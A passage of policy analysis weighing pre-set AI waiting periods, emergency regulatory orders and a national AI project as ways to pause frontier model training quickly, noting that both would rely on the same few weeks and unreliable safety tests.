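The objection applies most strongly to rules written during the crisis. If a waiting period were already law, each new model would trigger its own 60- or 90-day wait without another vote. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could require companies to slow down today with very little preparation, but it accepts that an agency with power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. The AI Futures Project would also let officials relax the risk limit if China sped up. ARI would allow emergency orders for sudden dangers, which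 the courts could review quickly.

An existing project could respond faster, since its director could stop a training run within the hour, while a company might challenge a regulator's order in court. But creating the project would first require new legislation and months of combining the labs' staff and software. If the intelligence explosion had already begun, Congress would have to set up the project at the same pace that Aschenbrenner considers too slow for regulation.

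Faster orders would not give anyone more time to understand the model. The project's scientists would have the same few weeks and the same unreliable tests as a regulator's assessors to decide whether a new system was safe.
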